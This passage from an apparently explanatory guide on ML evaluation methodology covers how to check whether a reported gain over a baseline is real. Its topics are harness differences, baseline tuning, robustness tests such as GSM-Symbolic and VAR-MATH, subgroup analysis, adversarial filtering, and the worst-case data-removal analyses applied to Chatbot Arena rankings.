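A model can also look better because it had more attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a question 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps*, papers have repeatedly reported the trained model's pass@k next to the starting model's score from far fewer attempts.

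The same paper rescored about 40 models with one parser, one family of prompts and an average of 32 answers per question. In 14 comparisons of trained models, the published score was higher than the new one eight times and lower six times, and some of the differences arose only because the sources used different metrics. The relevant figure for a claim is the gain over the starting model in the same harness. The table shows this gain for four models that all began as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 31.15% on AIME'24 and averaged 49.46% over six mathematics tests.

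| Model | Published AIME'24 score | Score in the common harness | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.70% | 30.94% | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| STILL-3 | 39.33% | 31.46% | +0.31 | +1.27 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.10% | 38.54% | +7.39 | +6.18 |
| Nemotron v1 | 48.13% | 45.62% | +14.47 | +10.71 |

Two of the gains are substantial and two are close to zero. Hochlehnert's group had measured a gain of 6.0 points for STILL-3 on the same 30 problems, with a standard error of 2.3, compared with at most about 1.3 for the new estimate. The two estimates are about 2.2 standard errors apart, so chance could explain the difference, though harness settings may have contributed.

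The paper doesn't seem to apply its own standard to Oat-Zero, a trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's scores all correspond to a whole number of correct answers in a single run, such as 26.67% (8 of 30) on AIME'24, so they are probably not averages of 32 answers like the rest. This makes its apparent gain of 11 points on MATH500 less certain.

Giving two models the same number of attempts does not always give them the same compute. On AIME'24, the typical answer from the starting model was 16,363 tokens long, while Nemotron's answers were about half that length. Limiting both models to 8,000 tokens would favour Nemotron, because more than half of its answers would be complete but fewer than half of the starting model's would. Longer reasoning can also raise scores substantially. Qwen3-4B scored 21.9% on AIME'24 with its "thinking" mode off and 72.4% with it on, so a team that forgot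 to turn it on for the baseline could report a gain of about 50 points without improving the model.

The paper recommends plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for the starting and trained models, with at least three seeds. If the starting model catches up after enough attempts, training has mostly taught it to find answers it could already reach in fewer attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually does more than this. Some studies find that the gap closes, while others, with longer training, report solutions that repeated sampling from the starting model doesn't find.

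### Checking a comparison

The best first step is to reproduce the baseline's published score before running the new method. A score of 64% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so a result of 62% is no cause for concern, but 49% means that something is wrong. The comparison is only valid if both scores come from the same test. In the discussion of the seven papers, the reader first compared the 49.4% with a figure of 55.4% from Qwen's developers, but that figure was for the full MATH dataset, not MATH500.

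Both methods should go through the same harness. A program can compare the two configuration files and list every difference for the team to justify. Different learning rates are often justified, but it is hard to think of a good reason for different parsers.

The harness should also count the answers it could not parse. If baseline B scores s, and a share u of its answers could not be parsed and were marked wrong, its real score is between s and s + u. A gain larger than u would therefore remain even if all the unparsed answers were correct. For example, if B scores 49% with 20% unparsed and A scores 64% with none, the gain is only 15 points, so parsing failures could explain all of it. If B's unparsed answers were right as often as the rest, its real score would be 49/0.8, or about 61%, and the gain would be only about three points.

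Missing answers may also be refusals, in which case it helps to compare accuracy on the questions both models answered. In one such comparison from *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps*, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no readable answer to 1,136 factual questions, compared with 103 for a reasoning model of the same size. On the questions both answered, the reasoning model was slightly less accurate, at 10.0% against 12.5%.

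The team should record how many tuning trials each method had. The best of 20 trials benefits from more luck than the best of two, as with seeds. Methods should have at least equal numbers of trials, but the comparison can still be unfair, because a method with more settings may need more trials, and the list of values tried can suit one method better than another.

A reviewer who can't run a full search can still learn a lot from two more runs of the baseline, one at a third of its learning rate and one at three times the rate. In the LoRA experiment, raising the rate from 0.00002 to about three times that increased the baseline's accuracy from 9.12% to 13.23%. PiSSA's accuracy at the original rate was 13.67%, so that one extra run would have removed nine-tenths of its gain over the baseline. The learning rate is the right setting to vary first. With PiSSA's rate fixed at 0.00002, changing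 the batch size never raised its accuracy above 16.1%, but changing the rate raised it to about 20.6% at any of the three batch sizes.

The last check is to add a competitor so simple that it should lose badly. For the X-rays, this could be logistic regression on the patient's age and the average brightness of the image. For a model trained to reason, it could be the same model before that training, with a few worked examples in its prompt. For forecasts, it is often the prediction that nothing will change, as in the research on civil wars. If the simple method comes close to A, then either B was a poor choice or doing well on the test doesn't require what A offers. If it loses badly, B may still not be the strongest rival available, which only someone who knows the field can judge.

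## Does the gain survive changed inputs and settings?

A lead over a well-tuned baseline may still depend on details of the test set, such as the wording of its questions or the hospital that took its X-rays. The fifth assumption behind the X-ray claim is that the gain holds beyond that test set. Stress tests can check this, but people often use them to check whether the new method's score holds, rather than its gain over the baseline. If the method's accuracy falls by ten points when somebody rewords the questions, its score depends on the wording, but its gain may not, because the baseline may have lost ten points too.

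Let A and B be the two scores on the original test, and A′ and B′ the scores after the change. The change in the gain is

(A′ − B′) − (A − B).

Suppose A falls from 80 to 70 and B from 75 to 69. The gain shrinks from 5 points to 1, a change of −4. If B had fallen to 60 instead, the gain would have doubled to 10, even though A fell by the same amount. The formula is equivalent to (A′ − A) − (B′ − B), so a reader can calculate the change in the gain just from how far each method fell.

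### Error bars for a change in the gain

If the changed questions are rewrites of the originals, the tester can calculate (a′ − b′) − (a − b) for each question. Here a and b are the scores of the new method and the baseline on the original question, a′ and b′ are their scores on the rewrite, and each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of these values is the change in the gain, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of original questions. If each question has several rewrites, the tester first averages over them, so that each original question counts once.

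If the changed set has different questions, the two gains are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired gain is about the same as that of one model's score. If each set in the example has 1,000 questions, that is 1.3 points before the change and 1.4 after. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.9 points, which puts the −4 point change in the gain 2.1 standard errors from zero. With 500 questions in each set, the same change would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

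A stress test therefore needs about twice as many questions to detect a change in the gain as a comparison needs to detect a gain of the same size. With 100 questions in each set, the standard error of the change would be about six points, so a five-point gain could vanish without the change being statistically significant. It is safer to report the new gain with its own interval than to say that the gain "did not change significantly".

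### ImageNet's replacement test set

The rebuilt ImageNet test set shows how different the two questions are. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found that the new scores followed a straight line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Every model scored more than ten points lower on the new pictures, but a one-point gain on the old pictures became, on average, a 1.11-point gain on the new ones. PNASNet's lead over ResNet-152 grew from 4.6 to 5.2 points. Small gains were less likely to survive. PNASNet had led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old pictures, but both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

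On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the slope was 1.69. The best model's lead over a basic ResNet grew from 4.9 to 10.3 percentage points. Part of that growth comes from measuring the lead in percentage points, because scores near 100% leave little room for a lead. The best model's odds of a right answer were 4.3 times the ResNet's on the old pictures and 3.7 times on the new ones. When scores start near 100% or end near chance, it helps to calculate the change in the gain in both percentage points and odds.

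Much of the fall on ImageNet came from how the team chose the new pictures. It had matched them to the old ones by how often human raters agreed with the label, and those measurements were noisy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the agreement again and corrected for the noise, which left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The fall was therefore mostly not a measure of how badly the models generalise. The finding about their order didn't depend on the correction.

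### Kinds of change, and how to keep the answer known

CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020), a set of tests for language-processing programs, distinguishes input changes that should not affect the answer from those that should shift it in a known direction. Gardner et al. (2020) proposed *contrast sets*, in which experts edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Newer tests add other kinds of change, and software can automate most of the work in all of them.

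| Change | How a program makes it | How to check the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, new names | A language model paraphrases, or a script swaps names | Compare the quantities, read a sample, discard ambiguous pairs |
| New numbers | A template draws new values | A formula gives the answer, and must give the old one for the old values |
| Contrast pair | A model or script edits the fact that decides the answer | Someone works out the new answer independently |
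| Corrupted input | A script adds typos, noise or padding | Undo the change by program, or confirm that people can still answer |
| Hard or selected subset | A filter drops questions that other models solve | Recheck the labels, since wrong ones tend to survive the filter |
| Worst-off subgroup | A script groups cases by a recorded field, such as age | Check that labels are equally reliable in every group |
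| New data source | The team repeats the collection elsewhere | Apply the same labelling rules and compare the labellers' agreement |
| Another base model | The team repeats the training from a different model | The test set stays the same |

Templates are the most reliable way to test changed inputs. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) starts from a problem in which two cyclists set off towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The task is to find how far from the first city they meet. The template replaces the speeds with x and y, so the answer becomes 45x/(x + y). The original speeds give 27 miles, and any other pair gives a new problem with a known answer.

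Reversible changes are nearly as safe, because a script can check that the original problem is recoverable. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order, and confirmed by script that each original could be recovered exactly. Paraphrases can't be checked this way because they have no exact inverse. *GSM-Plus* (2024) used GPT-4 to draft eight kinds of variation on school mathematics problems, which is quick but can introduce errors. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) made smaller edits, changing names in 341 problems and number formats in 336 (for instance, "$5" to "5 dollars"), and discarded any pair that became ambiguous.

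Some tests apply a change at several strengths. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) does this for rewording, noise, formatting and padding. Scoring the new method and the baseline at each strength would show where the gain starts to shrink, which is more informative than a single pass-or-fail result.

### Old problems with new numbers

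*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known template test, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, with conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. The team read ten variants per template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the variant scores. The team suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

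Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. Because the 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, the researchers resampled whole problems, each with all its variants, 2,000 times. Only eight models then showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight, so some models may have had trouble with arithmetic rather than with unfamiliar problems.

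The re-analysis doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score of 80% on the 100 original problems has a standard error of four points, so a fall of several points could go undetected. Both papers examine whether scores fall, so neither settles whether one model's lead over another would survive.

VAR-MATH allows that calculation because its tables include models before and after reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues emphasise a strict score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all of its variants, of which there are up to five. On that score, the trained models fell by an average of 47.9% on AMC23 and 58.8% on AIME'24. But a model that solves each variant 80% of the time, independently, would solve all five only 33% of the time, even if it had memorised nothing. The average over variants is therefore fairer to compare with an ordinary score. The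 table uses that average to show each trained model's gain over its starting model, in points. It omits two trained models that had a different starting model.

| Trained model | AMC23, original | AMC23, new numbers | AIME'24, original | AIME'24, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 21.4 | 27.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 24.5 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.7 | 31.7 | 23.2 | 14.4 |
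| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.9 | 58.3 | 42.9 | 43.0 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 53.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 39.0 |

All five models scored lower on the new AMC23 problems, but the three smaller models' gains over their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, grew because its score fell further than theirs, from 36.9% to 22.7%. The contamination formula predicts this pattern, since memorised answers help the weaker reasoner more and hide part of a real gain. On AMC23, the training seems to have helped at least as much with new numbers as with old ones, although Yao and colleagues conclude that some reinforcement-learning methods rely on superficial shortcuts.

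Oat-Zero's gain on AIME'24 shrank by 8.8 points. That is fewer than three of the 30 problems, and only 24 could be turned into templates, so it is weak evidence about the training method. The same caution applies to the one reversal among the larger models, where SRPO led DAPO by 3.9 points on AIME'24 but trailed it by 4.0 with new numbers. DAPO was ahead on both versions of AMC23 and AIME'25.

### Problems with new rules

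Changing only the numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) also tested changes after which the original method no longer works. It modified each of 279 hard problems in two ways, one simple and one hard, and every model did worse on the hard set. Many errors came from applying a memorised technique that no longer suited the problem.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested models on problems that replace a known rule with a false one. One problem defines speed as time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that covers 120 km in two hours. Under this rule the answer is 1/60, but the model answered 60, which is correct only under the usual definition. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on problems with a false rule. A 3-billion-parameter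 version fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so unclear problems can't explain most of the 34-point fall. But their criteria did not include whether the recorded answers, written by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right.

The paper gives no score for the untrained models on the altered problems, so readers can't tell how much of the gain from reinforcement learning survived. If the untrained 7-billion-parameter model would have scored 35%, most of the gain survived, but if it would have scored 45%, training made the model worse on these problems. The published scores do show that the larger model's lead over the smaller one halved, from 10.6 points to 5.2.

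*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about what story characters think and want, either by imitating solutions or by reinforcement learning. It then tested them with tiny edits meant to reverse the answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". Scores fell by 17.1% and 14.1% for the imitation-trained models, and by 7.9% and 4.7% for those trained with reinforcement learning. If these are percentage points, the edits shifted the comparison in favor of reinforcement learning by more than nine points in both cases, whatever the original scores were. Most of the remaining errors with reinforcement learning came from edits that had left the right answer unclear. Removing those pairs of original and edited examples is reasonable, but only if the same pairs are removed for both methods.

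A higher score doesn't guarantee a smaller drop when the inputs change. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) altered the data and statistical evidence given to eight AI models working as science agents. Accuracy dropped by 34 to 53 points, while the agents' progress through the task dropped by less than four points. Some of the better agents lost more than weaker ones, and a larger loss can erase a better agent's lead.

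### Subgroups and new sources

An overall gain is an average over different kinds of cases, so the gain can be negative for some of them. If A beats B by three points overall but trails by four points on children, a children's hospital should not switch to A. A program can calculate the gain for each value of every recorded field in seconds.

The danger is that the worst of many groups looks bad by luck. In the version of the X-ray claim where A alone was right on 65 images and B alone on 35, the gain of three points had a standard error of about one. In a group of 50 patients, the standard error is about 4.5 points. If the true gain were three points in all of 20 such groups, the worst would still show A about five points behind on average. The team should name its groups in advance, or find the worst group on half the data and measure its gain on the other half. (A search for the few individual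 cases that matter most, whatever they have in common, is a different test, which the next section covers.)

When the data has no obvious field to group by, examples can be grouped by their similarity to the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and measured the gain over the untrained models on five sets of 80 problems, ordered from most to least similar to the training problems.

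| Model | Most similar | Second | Third | Fourth | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that narrow training eventually makes a model worse than it was before. The evidence that the gain shrinks is stronger than the evidence that it becomes a loss. If averaging over repeated answers reduces the error as much as it did in Wang's HumanEval example, each gain has a standard error of 1.5 to 3 points. The larger model's loss of 2.5 points could then easily be chance. The drop of 9.75 points between its first and last sets is about 2.3 standard errors of the difference, even if each gain has a standard error of 3 points.

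Test sets can also leave out whole parts of the population. If a share W of cases is missing, the gain on everyone is

(1 − W) × (gain on the cases kept) + W × (gain on the cases left out).

Suppose the X-ray test left out 60% of a hospital's patients. A's three-point gain would reverse overall only if the gain among the missing patients were more than 3/0.6 = 5 points lower than among those tested, so that A trailed by more than two points there. Li (2026) derives this kind of threshold in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* and applies it to published benchmarks. Seven of the ten benchmarks examined had excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated.

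An exclusion that large doesn't always matter. Li recovered the missing part of WN18RR, a test of predicting links between word meanings, and retrained the models on the fuller data. One of the 15 pairs of models changed order. DistMult had led ConvE by 0.0057 AUC on the kept candidates, but ConvE led by 0.0104 when the excluded ones were added. DistMult stayed ahead on another common metric that rewards putting the right answer near the top. The reversal also disappeared when Li weighted the excluded words so that they were as well represented in training as the kept ones.

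Data from new sources is a harder test in medicine, where each hospital has its own patients and practices. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites an earlier study in which several leading methods designed to handle such differences did not improve predictions of death across the hospitals in a large intensive-care database. The ranking of methods can also depend on what changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) altered five parts of a simulated task. The algorithm DQN recovered best when the task's dynamics changed, but its performance stayed well below its earlier level when the starting positions changed. A2C largely recovered from new starting positions but not from new dynamics.

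### A gain that belongs to the base model

A training method can have a large effect on one model and none on another. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested several surprising reinforcement-learning results on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the gain over the untrained model on MATH500, on puzzles with newly defined operators ("Operation") and on synthetic logic puzzles (SynLogic).

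| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | +30.2 | +6.1 | +55.2 | +15.6 | +41.1 | +20.2 |
| Random rewards | +16.7 | −5.7 | +26.4 | +8.8 | +8.7 | −0.8 |
| Rewards for matching the model's most common answer | +28.6 | +5.2 | +29.2 | +6.8 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| One selected training example | +24.4 | −2.2 | +42.0 | +8.8 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

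Only correct rewards gave a sizeable gain in every column. Training on a single example looked almost as good as full training for Qwen on MATH500, but it did nothing for either model on SynLogic. Training only on wrong answers gave similar results. It brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH500, against 71.0% for standard training, but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic, against 42.6%.

The choice of baseline affects whether a gain counts as surviving a change of model. On MATH500, the gain from correct rewards over no training is 24.1 points smaller with Llama than with Qwen, and the gain from random rewards shrinks by almost as much. The advantage of correct rewards over random ones is therefore similar for both models, at 13.5 points with Qwen and 11.8 with Llama. On the Operation puzzles, that advantage falls from 28.8 points with Qwen to 6.8 with Llama, perhaps partly because Llama started at 60.4% and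 Qwen at 27.2%.

*Mirage or Method?* attributes the pattern to how well a model can already do the task, measured by pass@k. Weak training signals bring out abilities the model already has, but unfamiliar tasks need correct rewards. The Operation results are evidence against contamination being the only cause, because both models gained from random rewards even though neither could complete any of the Operation questions word for word.

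The explanation doesn't fit every result. Llama's MATH500 score rose by 8.7 points when the team trained it on the test questions, using its own most common answers as labels, although the paper classes Llama as weak at mathematics. Some of Qwen's gain may also come from format, because rewarding only the form of the answer raised its MATH500 score by 14.5 points, close to the 16.7 from random rewards. The table doesn't report variation between training seeds, so the small differences in it mean little. Still, Wu and colleagues make a strong case that a training result from one family of models should count only as a result about that family. Repeating both trainings on a second base model takes far more compute than rewording questions, so a small model is a sensible place to start.

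### Test questions selected against one model

Benchmark builders often remove questions that existing models answer correctly. Suppose models A and B each solve 60% of 1,000 questions, with independent errors, and a builder keeps only the 400 that A failed. A now scores 0% on its recorded answers and B scores about 60%, although they are equally good. In practice, models fail on many of the same questions, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

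Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a filter called AFLite. It represents each question by the internal activity of one model, the adversary, and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. It then drops the questions that most classifiers get right, and repeats. With the strongest of 18 adversaries, no model scored above 45% on a three-answer test where most had scored 80% to 90% before filtering. Models built from the same base as the adversary did especially badly. The ranking of the other models changed with the choice of adversary, partly because their scores were all close to guessing and so differed little. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human labellers disagreed.

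Builders of newer benchmarks test each question on a panel of models and keep it if few enough of them solve it. When the other models' results leave a question right at the threshold, one model's result decides whether it stays, and the question is dropped only if that model solves it. Li shows that a model's place on the panel therefore can't raise its own score on the questions kept. In the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the panel models were also penalized when they answered a different form of prompt. Filling half the panel with one family of models put other models from that family at a small disadvantage too.

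Filtering out the questions one model can answer by a shortcut can also leave in questions that other models can answer that way. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter meant to remove legal multiple-choice questions that models could answer from the options alone. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% with the question hidden, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on the same items under the same condition. Comparing the two models on this set would be unfair to Haiku and would reward GPT-5.6 for something other than legal knowledge. It is fairer to filter with a model unrelated to the models being compared, and to report the gain on the unfiltered questions too.

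Keeping only questions that a model solved has the opposite effect. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) studies problems that a model originally got right every time, and classifies its answer to each by the largest fall in accuracy across seven kinds of rewrite. Accuracy that starts at 100% cannot rise, so some of the fall may be ordinary variation between runs. This selection is acceptable for studying which answers are fragile, but when comparing models A and B, keeping only the questions that A solved would make A lose more accuracy than B even if the rewrites had no effect.

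### Changes picked afterwards, and changes nobody will meet

Critics and authors who test enough changes can each find a result that supports their view of the gain. With 20 independent changes and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. If seven changes had no real effect and each was measured with a standard error of two points, the worst would still show a loss of about 2.7 points on average. The remedy is to choose the changes before testing any of them, report every result and correct for the number of tests. Li chose the WN18RR analysis before training any model on the fuller data, which makes its single reversal more credible than one found by searching.

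Changes in rank between models with similar scores deserve little weight. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranked models under three versions of its prompts. The rankings agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.683, where 1 is identical order, so about one pair of models in six swapped places. Most of these pairs had similar scores, and the top and bottom groups stayed apart. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowers most models' scores, but such a general drop is no reason to doubt a large gain.

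Some changes are so artificial that a failure has no practical importance. The Robust Reasoning Benchmark includes problems written in a zigzag across a grid and pairs of problems interleaved letter by letter. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, while the leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy, except that Claude refused many of the prompts. A refusal lowers the score but doesn't show that the model reasons badly. The models also had to decode and solve each problem within 32,000 tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted answers cut off at that limit as wrong.

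Such tests are still useful for checking claims that a method produces general reasoning, which should include following an explicit decoding rule. They are of little use for claims about X-rays, where the likely changes are a different scanner, a different hospital and next year's patients.

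## Does the gain survive the removal of a few data points?

A tester can check whether a gain depends on a few data points by deleting the test items that favour A most and seeing whether A still leads. The *worst-case subset* is the small set of data points whose removal changes a conclusion most. This check uses the original test set, whereas rewording the questions or changing the hospital shows whether the gain holds on other data. The models don't need retraining, so the check takes almost no computation once the tester has a result for each item.

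### A lead of 12 questions

Suppose A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 60 right that B misses, and B gets 48 right that A misses, so A leads by 12 questions, or 1.2 percentage points. The lead shrinks only if we delete some of the 60 questions that A alone got right. Deleting 12 of them produces a tie, and deleting 13, or 1.3% of the test set, puts B ahead by 48 to 47.

That lead could easily be due to chance, since it is only 12/√108, or about 1.2, standard errors. But suppose the test has 10,000 questions in the same proportions, so that A alone is right on 600 and B alone on 480. The lead is now 120/√1,080, or about 3.7, standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 0.03% of the time. Yet deleting 121 of the questions that only A got right, still about 1.2% of the test, would reverse it.

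More data make a gain more significant by shrinking the standard error, but they don't make it less fragile in this sense, because the share of items that must be removed to reverse it stays the same. For accuracy, deleting just over g% of the items can reverse a gain of g points. In the X-ray claim, removing 31 of the 1,000 images is enough, whether the two programs disagreed on 100 images (a gap of three standard errors) or on 300 (1.7 standard errors).

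When the metric is accuracy, this check gives no information beyond the size of the gain. It is informative when some data points count for much more than others, as they can in a regression, a ranking built from votes, or an average with a few huge values. In those cases, finding the subset whose removal shrinks the gain most takes some work.

### Finding the worst-case subset

Trying every subset takes too long. There are over a billion ways to remove four points from 400, and testing them all at one second each would take 33 years. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) replaces the search with a calculation. It gives each data point n a weight w_n, which is 1 if the point stays and 0 if it is removed, and treats the estimate φ as a function of all the weights. The method has four steps.

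1. Compute φ with every weight at 1.
2. For each point, compute the influence ψ_n = ∂φ/∂w_n, the rate at which the estimate changes with that point's weight.
3. Removing a set of points lowers φ by roughly the sum of their influences. Remove the points with the largest influences, one after another, until the predicted φ changes sign.
4. Recompute φ exactly without those points.

A reversal confirmed by the fourth step is certain, because anyone can delete the listed points, rerun the analysis and see the sign change. But the procedure can miss a reversal, because the third step adds up influences as if each point acted alone. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with a line fitted to five points. Point A has the largest influence by itself, but the three points whose joint removal flattens the line most do not include A. Each of those three looks unimportant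 while the other two are still there. Removing points one at a time and recalculating after each removal doesn't help, because that search removes A first and never puts it back.

For a regression with one coefficient of interest, Konrad and Kuschnig found an exact solution. Let x_i be the predictor (after adjusting for any other variables) and r_i the residual, the part of the outcome that the line misses. Removing a set S lowers the coefficient by exactly

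Σ x_i r_i (over the removed points) / Σ x_i² (over the remaining points).

Their program starts from a guess η for the largest possible value of this ratio. It scores every point by x_i r_i + ηx_i², takes the k highest, computes the true ratio for that set and uses it as the next guess. When the set stops changing, no other set of k points has a larger effect. This typically takes three rounds, and less than a fifth of a second for a million rows. In this setting, if the search finds no set of k points whose removal overturns the result, no such set exists. The same is true for accuracy, because each question counts the same regardless of which others are removed.

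Broderick and colleagues' best-known example is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The approximation predicted that removing one particular household would raise the estimate by 4.95, and rerunning the analysis without it gave +0.40. Removing 15 households gave an estimate of +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which would normally count as a significant benefit. That last standard error is not reliable, however, because its formula assumes that nobody chose the data for their effect on the answer.

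### How many points a clear result can lose

Removing one household in 16,500 can change the sign of this estimate, but the estimate was less than one standard error from zero. A bound from the same paper implies that removing a single point could hardly have reversed a clear result.

Let σ be the standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the number of data points. For an average gain, σ is the standard deviation of the per-item differences between A and B. Under the linear approximation, removing a share α of the data can move the estimate by at most σ√(α(1 − α)). Reversing a gain of z standard errors means moving the estimate by zσ/√N, which requires removing at least about z² points. Reversing a result that is barely significant at the 5% level (z = 1.96) therefore takes at least four removals, and reversing one at five standard errors takes at least 25.

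The minimum applies only in the extreme case where the removed points all have the same influence and carry the whole gain. If the influences follow a normal distribution, removing the worst 1% moves the estimate by 0.0266σ. A significant gain must exceed 1.96σ/√N, which is larger than 0.0266σ on a test with fewer than about 5,400 items. So on a benchmark of a few hundred questions, removing the worst 1% will seldom overturn a significant result, and the check is most useful on large datasets. Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of the data from a large study of public health insurance in Oregon reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results they examined survived the removal of 5% or 10%.

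### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings of language models often rest on votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that users prefer model i to model j is

1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))),

and the scores θ are those that fit all the votes best. A vote's influence depends on how surprising it is. If a strong model beats a weak one the scores hardly move, but an upset moves them a good deal.

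*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) applied Broderick's method to an early public release of these votes. Removing two of the 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a far weaker model on a programming question. (The paper is inconsistent about which version originally led, but removing a model's losses can only help it, so the version that lost these votes must have been second.) When Huang's team had a newer model, GPT-5.1, compare the answers, it chose GPT-4's both times.

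Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed in place in 77% of the trials. That is a poor result, although they present it as evidence that the ranking is stable under random removal and fragile only in the worst case. Removing a random 1% typically shifts an estimate by only a tenth of its standard error, since √(0.01/0.99) is about 0.1. If shifts that small changed the leader in 23% of the trials, the lead was only about 0.07 standard errors. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and an ordinary confidence interval would have shown it.

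For the same reason, surviving random removal is weak evidence of a real lead. A lead of 0.3 standard errors, which is far from significant, would survive the random loss of 1% of the data more than 99% of the time. The leader stayed first in every trial on the eight other datasets that Huang's team tested.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the exercise on most of the same data. The table shows how many votes or games each study had to remove to change the leader.

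| Dataset | Votes or games | Huang and colleagues | Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Smaller figure as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 0.17% |
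| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 2.7% |

Both teams confirmed their reversals by recomputing the scores, so where their counts differ, the smaller one is closer to the true minimum and the larger one came from a worse search. The clearest case is WebDev Arena, where the larger count makes the leaderboard look ten times sturdier than it is. Oyarhoseini and colleagues, who reported that count, also counted how many votes they would have to switch from one model to the other. Switching one vote should do about as much as removing two. On Vision Arena they needed 25 switches or 50 removals, and on MT-Bench 46 or 92. On WebDev Arena they needed 12 switches but 179 removals, which suggests that their search missed a much smaller set.

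MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, has the most robust ranking in the table. Huang and colleagues credit the questions and the experts. They may be right, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, and its leader, GPT-4, was well ahead of the runner-up, Claude-v1. The team's follow-up on Chatbot Arena shows how much the margin matters. The number of votes they had to remove to change the leader rose from two to 38 when they first deleted every vote involving the second-placed model, and to 63 when they deleted those involving the second to fifth models.

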